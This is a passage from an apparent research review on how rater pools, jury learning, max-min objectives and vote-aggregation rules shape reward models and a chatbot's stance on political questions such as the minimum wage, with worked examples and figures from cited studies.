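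Pairwise-calibrated sets have the same problem, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. The same votes fit both a set with one reward function for each camp and a set with all six possible rankings, weighted 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent like the earlier pool without opposing blocs. A chatbot that gives each answer in proportion to its share of first choices would never give M under the two-camp set, but would give it 30 percent of the time under the six-ranking set.

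Fang and colleagues prove a more general result for mean-variance models. Adding the same constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number, leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Their remedy is to collect two rough quality labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If c₁ and c₂ are the two thresholds on the satisfaction scale, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ gives the share of judgments above each threshold, then

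σ = (c₂ − c₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

For example, if 84 percent of judgments are above 0.25 and 50 percent are above 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.5. But the formula assumes that judgments follow a bell curve. For L, 60 percent of judgments are above both thresholds and 40 percent are below both, so z₁ equals z₂, the formula divides by zero, and no bell curve fits.

Fang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench. A plain mean-variance model reached 73.2 percent accuracy, compared with 71.7 percent for a Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote and 75.9 percent for one trained on majority labels. With the extra labels, accuracy rose to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. But these labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, so some of the gain may reflect those models' judgment. On political prompts, the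 labels could also carry over those models' political leanings.

### What to record about raters

Anonymous votes can't reveal average satisfaction, so Shirali and colleagues ask what else a developer needs to know about raters. They group raters into types with similar preferences and prove that, under weak conditions, votes can determine a ranking only if it is based on a weighted average of the types' rewards. Votes show how much better one answer is than another for a given type, but not that type's baseline satisfaction. A rule that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off type compares those baselines, so it needs information that votes don't contain. The same is true of a rule that maximizes a low percentile of satisfaction.

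At minimum, they ask for a record of which votes came from the same person, which doesn't require names or parties. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks L over M, and J the chance that the same rater would pick L twice. The variance in raters' chances of picking L is J − p², which equals τ/4. This variance is 0.24 if 60 percent of raters always pick L and the rest always pick M, and 0 if every rater picks L 60 percent of the time.

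Shirali and colleagues estimate J with a model trained on pairs of votes that one rater cast on different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The model then has to extrapolate to repeated questions, which it may never have seen. They use the estimated variance to correct DPO. In a small artificial problem, the correction moved the trained model closer to the one that maximizes average satisfaction, but not all the way.

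A developer who gets a vote from every type of rater on every pair can learn average satisfaction exactly, given enough data and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula within each type. The method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one rater from each camp compares L with M. The left-leaning rater picks L 71 percent of the time and the right-leaning rater picks it 2 percent of the time. These rates follow from the raters' satisfaction if they choose with some randomness. Both pick L about 1.8 percent of the time, and both pick M about 28 percent of the time. From the ratio between those two rates, the developer can calculate that M is 0.3 points more satisfying on average, with the camps weighted equally.

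If the raters in the minimum-wage example never waver, the two camps disagree on every pair and the method learns nothing. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any method that trains the chatbot directly on votes and is guaranteed to find the right average must discard every item on which the types disagree.

They suggest training a separate reward model for each type of rater, averaging the scores and relabelling the data with the result. This uses all the votes, but the developer has to record each rater's type and pay for several models. The scores may also not be comparable between types. The Bradley–Terry formula measures the gap between two answers by how consistently raters choose between them, so if one type votes more consistently, its raters will appear to care more and will have more influence on the average.

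## Juries with seats allotted to each side

A developer who trains a separate reward model for each camp still has to decide how much weight to give each one. A jury makes that decision explicit by giving each side a set number of seats. On a jury for questions about the minimum wage, right-leaning raters could hold six of 12 seats even if they make up only 40 percent of the rater pool.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Jury Learning* to classify online comments as toxic or acceptable, not to reward a chatbot's answers. Their results therefore show how well a jury can reproduce people's labels, but not how it would affect a chatbot's stance.

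### How jury learning works

The training data were 107,620 social media comments. Five people scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also reported their gender, race, political affiliation and other characteristics. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9 percent of the time.

A model first learns to predict how each rater would score a comment that nobody has rated. It bases each prediction on the comment's text and what it has learned about the rater and the rater's groups. The designer then allots the seats, for example six to liberals and six to conservatives. The program fills them with raters drawn at random from each group, predicts each juror's score and averages the 12 scores. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median of the averages.

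This median of means limits the influence of an unusual jury. If three juries average 0.8, 0.9 and 2.5, their median is 0.9, so the comment passes, while their mean of 1.4 would get it labeled toxic. The program also reports how many of the sampled juries agreed, and it can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict.

On new comments, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90. A version given each rater's groups, but not which individual was rating, was off by 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from information about the individual.

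Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) retested the design on five datasets in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity data. This may be partly because a jury of individuals needs earlier judgments from those individuals, and only 40 percent of the raters in the toxicity test had appeared in training, compared with 85 to 92 percent for the other datasets.

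Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to fill 12 seats by gender, race and politics, and analysed 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as a jury that matched the training data. The shares of liberals and conservatives didn't change significantly, while independents lost seats. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided raters more than usual. Some of those reversals may come from the different model rather than the seats, because the comparison changed both.

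### Twelve seats on the minimum wage

If every juror votes with their camp in the minimum-wage example, the result depends on how many seats each camp has and on what jurors are allowed to express. The table compares votes on pairs of answers, satisfaction scores averaged over the jury, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices.

| Seats (left–right) | Pairwise votes | Average scores for L, M and R | Instant runoff |
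|---|---|---|---|
| 6–6 | Every pair ties | 0.50, 0.80, 0.50: M wins | M goes out first, L and R tie |
| 7–5 | L wins | 0.58, 0.80, 0.42: M wins | L wins |
| 9–3 | L wins | 0.75, 0.80, 0.25: M wins | L wins |
| 10–2 | L wins | 0.83, 0.80, 0.17: L wins | L wins |

With pairwise votes, an evenly split jury deadlocks, but moving one seat to L's side makes L win both of its comparisons. With scores, M wins unless one side holds at least 10 seats. If both sides rated M at 0.5 instead of 0.8, all three answers would tie on an evenly split jury, and L would win if its side gained a seventh seat.

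The same choices matter when the jury supplies the training reward. Suppose the seats are split 7–5, the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1. If the reward is the jury's average score, the trained chatbot gives M 88 percent of the time. If the reward is an answer's average share of the pairwise votes, it gives L 62 percent of the time.

### A jury of reward models

Freedman (2026) applies the jury idea to reward models in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. Each juror is a personal reward model, built as a weighted mix of a few scoring functions that all jurors share. Adding a juror requires estimating only that person's weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a new model. When a user asks a question, the chatbot drafts several answers, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. This process does not change the chatbot's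 training.

The demonstration used invented jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral priorities Freedman specified by hand. Juries of 30 chose answers to three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on one question out of three. On gender equality, two rules most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite and the other two chose the 20th-century jury's. The voting rule mattered most when the jury was divided, which fits the minimum-wage table, but three questions and simulated people can't show how often this would happen in practice.

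Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't split its support, and language models tend to produce near-copies. In the minimum-wage example, that rule would never choose M, because M is nobody's first choice. A developer who wants the two-sided answer to be able to win needs a ballot that records second choices or degrees of satisfaction from the start.

### Protecting the worst-off group without seats

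A jury protects only the groups that its designer seats. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose raising the score of whichever group is worst off. They choose the chatbot π that maximizes

min over groups u of E[r_u] − β × KL(π, starting model)

where E[r_u] is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the chatbot's answers. In each round of training, the program finds the group with the lowest average and adjusts the chatbot to raise it.

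The method groups raters by their votes, so it requires a record of which votes came from the same person but doesn't require their party affiliation. It starts with a chosen number of reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their votes, retrains each model on its own raters' votes, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

If the group scores equal the satisfaction figures in the minimum-wage example, always giving M gives each camp a score of 0.8. Always giving L gives the right-leaning camp 0, and tossing a coin between L and R gives each camp 0.5. If the starting model gives L, M and R equally often and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives M 91 percent of the time. The result would be the same whether the raters split 90–10 or 60–40, as long as the method could still identify both camps.

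A jury with six seats for each side and averaged scores would produce the same result. *MPO* (2025) describes the max-min objective as a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to make the outcome as low as possible. Here each group's weight is one half, so the objective matches the jury's average.

The result changes if the group scores come from raters who always vote the same way on a given pair of answers. Each camp's reward model then places M exactly halfway between L and R, so M scores no better than a coin toss between them, and a model that starts out giving each answer a third of the time does not change. If raters were occasionally inconsistent, M would regain its advantage, as it does under majority voting.

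Chakraborty and colleagues tested the max-min method with GPT-4 playing two groups of raters with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the larger group's choices 72 percent of the time and the smaller group's 42 percent, worse than guessing. GPT-4 then judged trained chatbots against the untrained one on 50 prompts. In one test, the max-min chatbot won 57.5 percent of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 60 percent by the smaller group's, while the chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data won 55 and 45 percent. The smaller group therefore gained a lot and the larger group lost nothing, but these groups were artificial and cleanly separated.

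Protecting the worst-off group can let a tiny group control the outcome. Suppose five more raters join the 100. They think a chatbot shouldn't discuss wages at all, so they rate L, M and R at 0 and a refusal at 0.3. Everyone else rates the refusal at 0.1. If we ignore the penalty for leaving the starting model, the max-min chatbot refuses 80 percent of the time and gives M otherwise, which gives every group an average satisfaction of 0.24. If the chatbot always gave M, average satisfaction across all raters would be 0.76, so accommodating five people lowers it by 0.52. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum group size, which is another decision about who gets a seat.

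### Who should get the seats

The obvious way to allot seats is by each side's share of the population. This suits a developer who thinks raters have authority because they represent the public, and it corrects for a lopsided pool of hired raters. But with pairwise votes, it amounts to majority rule on a corrected pool, so the smaller side still loses every time. Twelve seats are also too few to track public opinion closely. If the public splits 52 to 48, each side gets six seats and the jury deadlocks, but if it splits 55 to 45, L gets seven seats and wins every vote.

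Equal seats for each side stop the larger one from winning by numbers alone. Gordon and colleagues cite two-chamber legislatures as an existing protection against unchecked majorities. But equal seats also give individuals unequal weight. If the public leans left by 60 to 40, each right-leaning person counts one and a half times as much as each left-leaning person. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, which doesn't have to pass a law and can present both sides' arguments. It is harder to defend as a general principle, because it would give a party with 5 percent support the same weight as one with 50 percent.

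Equal seats also lead to wrong answers on questions of fact. If jurors answered as Gallup's respondents did on the cause of global warming, a jury of six Democrats and six Republicans would cast, on average, about seven of its 12 votes for the correct answer, and some of the sampled juries would reject it. The developer should settle such questions by evidence before any jury votes.

A third option is to favour the people an issue affects. Ten of the 16 moderators said they prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted, and Gordon and colleagues let the seats change with the topic, for example by adding women when a comment concerns sexual harassment. This makes sense for insults, since their targets often understand them better. It works less well for policy. A higher minimum wage affects low-paid workers, people looking for work, owners of small businesses and their customers, and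 a jury may favour L if six seats go to low-paid workers but R if they go to café owners. On abortion, the two sides disagree about who counts as affected.

For political prompts where the dispute is about values, equal seats and scored ballots seem the most defensible of these options, because neither side can impose its first choice and an answer that both rate highly can win. However, scored ballots give raters a reason to exaggerate. On an even jury, left-leaning raters could stop M from winning by rating it below 0.2, although this would only produce a tie between L and R.

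Unlike an averaged reward, a jury lets outsiders see how the seats are allocated. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the allocation and letting people try other juries. They also warn that a company could pack a jury, or use one to avoid blame for its own decisions.

### Parties are not blocs

Giving one side a majority of the seats may not give it a majority of the votes, because members of the same party disagree with one another. Suppose left-leaning raters hold seven of the twelve seats, but a fifth of left-leaning raters prefer M to L. L then beats M in only 21 percent of the sampled juries, ties in 37 percent and loses in 42 percent, so the median jury is tied.

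Jury learning partly addresses this by sampling individual raters instead of treating each party as having one opinion, and by showing how often juries with the same seats reach different verdicts. This helps only if the model predicts individuals well, and recent tests suggest that group membership alone doesn't help much with that.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding raters' age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat for raters seen in training, but adding an identity number improved them much more. Neither made a noticeable difference for new raters. The demographic details had helped mainly when a rater's combination was unique, which suggests that the model was using them to identify individual raters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic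 Representations* (2026), however, found that rich combinations of traits explain a substantial part of the variation between raters.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a reply in favour of juries in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. Across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people judged the same text. Telling language models about raters' backgrounds and having them reason about the effect barely changed their accuracy in predicting individual judgments, from 58.7 to 58.8 percent. But when the researchers averaged the predictions over all of a text's raters, the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average, and a jury depends only on the average being right.

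But if groups differ so little in what offends them, changing the seats will seldom change the verdict. Seats matter most where party strongly predicts people's answers, as it does on some political questions. In Pew Research Center's survey on the cause of global warming, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, party would account for about 29 percent of the variation in answers, far more than any trait in the offensiveness data. Even so, guessing each person's answer from their party would be wrong 23 percent of the time.

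Data on how individuals rate chatbots are thin. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the PRISM ratings of 1,396 people. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of shared preferences improved them by 1.11. People differed in lasting ways, for example in how much they valued length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure those differences well. Less than a third of the conversations were about controversial topics, so the result is weak evidence about partisan prompts. A developer who wants to allot seats by party also needs to know raters' politics. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the preference dataset COMMUNITY records its raters' political stances.

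### Stereotyped jurors

A language model told to answer as "a strong Republican" tends to give a caricature of one, which makes it a poor way to fill a jury seat when real raters are scarce. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared simulated and real respondents to three American surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones, and simulated members of the same party were too alike. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol exaggerated the most of the three models tested, so stronger models don't necessarily fix the problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which political views explained about 10 percent of real people's differences over gender roles but 60 to 69 percent of simulated people's.

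A jury whose members are caricatures of their groups would deadlock or split on party lines where real people might agree. It could also misjudge the groups it is meant to protect. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 models as judges of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Black raters found comments slightly more offensive than the average rater did. Telling chat-trained models to answer as a Black rater raised their offensiveness scores by about 50 percent more than this real difference, and the scores ended up further from Black raters' judgments than they were without the instruction. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet asking for a woman's view also raised the scores.

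The usual ways of making a model's answers more varied, such as more random sampling or longer life stories, don't solve this. Bang and colleagues found that they made simulated people contradict themselves when asked again. Their method gives each simulated person fixed values and fixed departures from the party line, then adjusts the totals to match published polls. The results came closer to real respondents' answers but still didn't fully match them. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that a simpler approach, asking a model how a whole group's answers would be distributed, generally predicted polls better than simulating the group's members one at a time. A jury that averages scores could use such a distribution directly.

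The original jury learning design is less prone to stereotyping because it models each juror from that person's own labels. The risk returns for groups with few raters, where the model has to rely on other people's labels. Gordon and colleagues therefore block any seat that the data can't fill with enough real raters, which protects accuracy but excludes the smallest groups.

### Independents, small parties and other countries

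A jury split between two parties leaves out everyone else. Suppose left-leaning raters, right-leaning raters and independents get four seats each, and the independents all rank M first. M then beats both L and R by eight votes to four, even without scores. But if two independents vote like the left-leaning raters and two like the right-leaning raters, every pair ties again. The designer can't tell from the label "independent" which will happen, and needs those raters' actual judgments.

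On a jury of 12, a party with 4 percent support is entitled to about half a seat, which rounds to none. A jury of 100 would give it four seats, enough to decide a close vote but not to win one alone. That seems a reasonable share of influence for a small party. Because the jurors are simulated, a larger jury needs few extra resources once the developer has enough real raters to fill it.

American party labels mean little to users elsewhere. A developer could seat a different jury for each country, but would need raters and political data from each. All five of Orlikowski and colleagues' datasets had only American raters. The developer could instead allot seats by people's positions on the issue itself, such as support for or opposition to a higher minimum wage, which works wherever the issue is disputed.

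MaxMin-RLHF finds the camps from the votes, so it needs no labels. However, most disagreement in ordinary preference data concerns length, format and unclear prompts, so the method might well separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones. In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues set up one group to prefer positive answers and the other to prefer concise ones. To find political camps, a developer would have to use only political prompts, with answers of similar length and layout.

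## Who the raters are, and what changes when the pool or the rule changes

A jury can include only raters the developer has recruited. Majority labels and averaged scores depend even more directly on who the raters are. In the minimum-wage example, replacing 20 left-leaning raters with 20 right-leaning ones can reverse the chatbot's stance. But outsiders usually know little about raters' politics, and researchers have seldom tested how a pool's politics affects the finished model.

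### What makes a pool representative

A "representative" pool of raters can mean at least three things. It can match the population, with each group's share of the raters equal to its share of the public. If the public leans left by 52 to 48, then 52 of every 100 raters lean left. It can balance the parties, with the same number of raters from each party regardless of its public support. Or it can cover viewpoints, with at least one rater holding each position the chatbot will have to discuss. On wages, that would include someone who wants to abolish the minimum wage.

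Matching a population makes most sense for a developer who counts votes and wants the result to reflect public opinion. Balance suits a dispute with two main sides when the aim is an answer both can accept. Coverage matters most for juries and distributional models, because a developer can give a small group more weight only if the pool includes it.

Small pools often fail to match the public even when the developer recruits at random. OpenAI first hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT. If the public were evenly divided, a random pool of 40 would split 60–40 or more unevenly 27 percent of the time. With 115 raters, that would happen about 4 percent of the time.

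### Quotas, screening and reweighting

A quota reserves a number of places for a group, and it controls only the traits used to define those groups. Suppose the public is half men and half women and splits evenly between left and right, but 60 percent of the men and 66 percent of the women who sign up for rating work lean left. A pool of half men and half women drawn from those sign-ups would still be 63 percent left-leaning. A quota on party would fix this if enough people from each party sign up.

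Ali and colleagues tried to balance their raters by politics as well as by gender, age, ethnicity and country. They still ended up with 587 raters who called themselves liberal or rather liberal, 300 in the centre, and 208 who were conservative or rather conservative.

Screening removes raters who seem careless or unqualified. Ali and colleagues accepted only people with approval ratings above 95 percent on Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and used attention checks and a minimum completion time. They removed about a quarter of their recruits. Such checks don't require any particular opinion. Screening raters for agreement with the developer's staff or with other raters is riskier, because on political prompts it selects people for their views. A developer who asks raters about their politics before screening can see whether either kind of test removes more people from one side.

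Reweighting corrects a pool after recruitment. Each rater's votes get the weight

w = the group's target share / the group's share of the pool

and training multiplies the penalty for each vote by that weight. To make the 60–40 pool count as 50–50, each left-leaning rater gets a weight of 0.83 and each right-leaning rater 1.25.

Unequal weights make the results noisier. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of precision by calculating an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each rater's weight. In the minimum-wage pool, the 100 weighted raters would give the same precision as 96 equally weighted ones. Balancing the liberals and conservatives in Ali and colleagues' pool would mean counting each conservative 2.8 times as much as each liberal, which would reduce the effective sample size from 795 to 614.

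Reweighting also assumes that the raters recruited from a group resemble the rest of that group. Conservatives who do online rating work may be younger or less religious than other conservatives, and giving them more weight magnifies the effect of any such difference.

The rule for combining judgments determines how much this matters. The table shows the trained chatbot's most common answer on the minimum wage, assuming the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1.

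| Rule | 60–40 pool | 50–50 pool | 40–60 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score fitted to all votes | L, 93% | L, M and R, 33% each | R, 93% |
| Average of satisfaction ratings | M, 87% | M, 91% | M, 87% |
| Jury with six seats a side, averaged scores | M, 91% | M, 91% | M, 91% |

When the pool is balanced between the parties and the reward model fits a single score to the votes, every pair of responses that splits raters by party ties, so the chatbot keeps the leanings of its starting model. The same can happen when the developer discards contested items. Balancing the parties therefore stops the raters from pushing the chatbot to one side, but doesn't make it even-handed.

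### What is known about real pools

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI sent InstructGPT's raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics. American party labels would have meant little to most of these raters, although their judgments helped train a chatbot that Americans used.

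*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public preference datasets, including Community Alignment, which the paper introduced. HH is Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
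| Separate judgments for each rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US and UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

On average, each HH rater made nearly 1,500 comparisons. The dataset doesn't separate these judgments by rater, so outsiders can't reweight them or check whether the raters split into camps.

PRISM reports more about its raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited English speakers born in 75 countries and matched their US and UK samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. The samples were still somewhat skewed, which the team partly corrected. The standard background questions cover topics such as education, employment, religion and marital status, but not party or ideology.

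Community Alignment records political orientation, although its balanced samples don't control for it. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt instead of inferring it from votes on different prompts.

Information about raters is also scarce in research on hate speech. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 gave no rater demographics. Only 33 recorded age, 33 recorded gender, and three recorded political leaning.

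### Answers that all lean the same way

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. To find out how much this limits preference data, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries. For each of 60 everyday prompts, the researchers prepared answers that expressed opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, along with a balanced answer. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' answers matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

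Most datasets collect candidate answers by sampling independently from one or more models. Only 15 percent of sets of four answers sampled this way included at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model instead to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent.

This difference affected what models could learn. Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour particular values, using PRISM prompts and preferences chosen by GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models expressed the target values hardly more than before when trained on ordinary candidate answers, but beat the original models in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons when trained on the varied ones.

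The survey probably understates how much people like ordinary chatbot answers, because its main analysis leaves out the times respondents chose a standard answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Americans chose that answer 61 percent of the time. Some people may have picked it because it was better written, regardless of its values.

The same problem could arise with the minimum wage. If 5 percent of the starting model's answers are against the raise, a set of four will include at least one such answer only 19 percent of the time. The 40 right-leaning raters would usually have to choose between L and M, so they would look like supporters of M in the data. Recruiting more of them wouldn't reveal that they prefer R. The developer would have to write or request answers like R.

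### Ideology and labels in the 2024 election

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) looked for political differences between raters who judged posts about the 2024 US election. They hired 34 Americans through Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 posts from X, with three raters per post. The raters decided whether each post contained conspiracy theories, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire.

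Ideology predicted the speculation label best, with a Cramér's V of 0.27. This statistic measures the association between two sets of categories, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. For a yes-or-no label, it is

V = √(χ² / n)

where χ² measures how far the groups' labels depart from what would be expected if all groups labelled alike, and n is the number of judgments. Squaring V gives the share of the variation that the groups account for, so ideology accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in speculation labels. For conspiracy theories, V was only 0.06.

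Centrists used the speculation label most, and the correlation between being further right and using it was only about −0.07, so the result isn't mainly a left–right split. Raters further to the right applied the hate speech label more often, which is a clearer left–right pattern, with a correlation of about 0.14.

The study had too few conservatives to show much about them as a group. Five raters were conservative, one was very conservative, and three were Republicans. Each rater judged about 88 posts, so one person's habits could look like a group difference. If 30 percent of the variation in speculation labels came from personal habits unrelated to politics, a V of almost 0.2 would be typical even if ideology had no effect. Reweighting can't solve this problem. If the three Republicans counted as much as the 14 Democrats, each Republican would get 4.7 times the weight of a Democrat, and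 the 17 raters would provide only about as much information as ten equally weighted raters.

### What different pools choose and teach

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how the choice of raters affects which finished chatbot wins. They repeatedly drew small groups of raters, let each group pick the chatbot with the highest average rating, and measured how well that choice suited the wider population. Groups of ten made poor choices more often than groups of 100. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size.

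Groups of 100 white Americans tended to choose chatbots that were slightly better for the population as a whole, but worse for non-white people, than those chosen by representative groups. The overall average would hide that loss. Even the most popular chatbot in the US sample had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's top choice among the answers shown. The groups chose between existing chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from each pool.

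Ali and colleagues trained models on different pools of raters. They recruited 1,095 people, almost all from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five prompt–answer pairs on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All 1,761 pairs concerned gender. An uncensored language model wrote the answers and was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

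Among the American raters who named one of the two main parties, 281 were Democrats and 193 were Republicans, close to the 60–40 split in the minimum-wage example. Among the Germans, 266 named the Greens, the Left or the Social Democrats, and 84 named the Christian Democrats or the far-right AfD. The analysis places raters from both countries on one liberal–conservative scale, although Germans often use "liberal" for the pro-business Free Democrats.

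Conservatives rated the answers more favourably than liberals did on two of the five scales. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 1.27 times those of liberals for emotional awareness and 1.28 times for sensitivity. If 40 percent of liberals called an answer emotionally aware, for example, odds 1.27 times as high would mean that about 46 percent of conservatives did. The two groups didn't differ significantly on toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness. The paper's abstract gives the sensitivity figure, 27.9 percent higher odds, for emotional awareness.

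The team then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on liberal ratings and on an equal number of conservative ratings. GPT-4o-mini graded each trained model's answers as emotionally aware or not. On average, models trained on liberal ratings gave about five more emotionally aware answers per 100 than models trained on conservative ratings (a gap of 0.049). The gap between models trained on ratings from white and Black raters was similar, at 0.046.

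This is evidence that a pool's politics can change a model's behaviour, even on prompts that aren't about party politics. But the direction of the gap depends on the grader. GPT-4o-mini's definition of emotional awareness may be closer to the liberal raters', in which case models trained on liberal ratings would score higher. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its grades 85 percent of the time, but a fairer check would use graders from both sides.

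Raters within each group also often disagreed with one another, so a model trained on "conservative feedback" learned from conflicting judgments. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. The conservative figure is based on limited data, because the average pair had only 0.6 conservative raters.

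### The same ratings under five rules

Ali and colleagues also trained the models on toxicity ratings from the whole pool, combined under five different rules. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows how much lower the average score was than that of the untrained models. Every rule except the first leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 pairs. The consensus figure is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement.

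| Rule | Fall in toxicity | Labels available for training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings for each pair | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Keep the majority rating | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only pairs with full consensus | 0.039 | About 260 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens training. The amount of data could also explain the result. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of pairs, so the full dataset had about 21 times as many labels as the consensus set. A model trained on 260 randomly chosen ratings might have done just as badly. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that agreed items are less useful for training than contested ones.

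Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because both leave one label per pair. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, and it came close to the result from using all ratings, with only a third as many labels. This supports Ali and colleagues' view that minority ratings are worth using.

Majority voting was at an unusual disadvantage here, however, because each pair had only 3.1 raters on average, they chose among five ratings, and the program broke ties at random. Two raters who disagreed always tied, as did three who each gave a different rating, so the "majority" rating was often one person's rating picked by chance. This may explain why majority voting did little better than keeping one rater's judgment. The majority label would be much more stable if 100 raters chose between two options.

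Other training choices also affected how much toxicity fell. The drop was 0.242 with a five-point rating scale and 0.198 with a two-point scale, although the two-point scale also left less data because it removed neutral ratings. In a separate test that trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reduced it by 0.020. The gap between these two methods is larger than the gap between majority voting and keeping all ratings.

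The experiment's biggest limitation for partisan disputes is that liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly in how they rated toxicity, so the disagreement it studied was mostly not political. Most people also want chatbots to be less toxic, but they don't similarly agree on whether a chatbot should move left or right on wages. Keeping all the ratings may be the best way to reduce toxicity, but it may still leave 60 raters to determine the model's political stance.

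### Experiments that measure stance

Few experiments appear to have trained a chatbot on real partisan raters' votes and then measured its political stance. The closest, by Törnberg and colleagues, used synthetic feedback from pools that were 90 percent one party. Real raters would be less consistent and a 60–40 pool less extreme, so the effect could be much smaller than the one they found.

Other researchers have changed models' stances by choosing the training material instead of the raters. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used DPO with right-leaning preference data to move Llama 3 8B to the right on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes versions of OpenAI models fine-tuned on left-leaning, right-leaning or depolarizing text. The right-leaning version moved right on four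 political tests, and the depolarizing version ended up closer to the centre after fine-tuning on only 14,293 pieces of text. This supports the worry that a few thousand political items in a preference dataset could have a large effect.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) had a different aim, which was to make a model present various parties' positions accurately. It fine-tuned the model on material from Smartvote, a Swiss service that compares voters' views with those of candidates, and had a political science graduate compare the model's answers with those of other models. This tests whether a model can describe each side on request, which is useful for writing an answer like M. It doesn't test which side the model takes when a user asks a neutral question.

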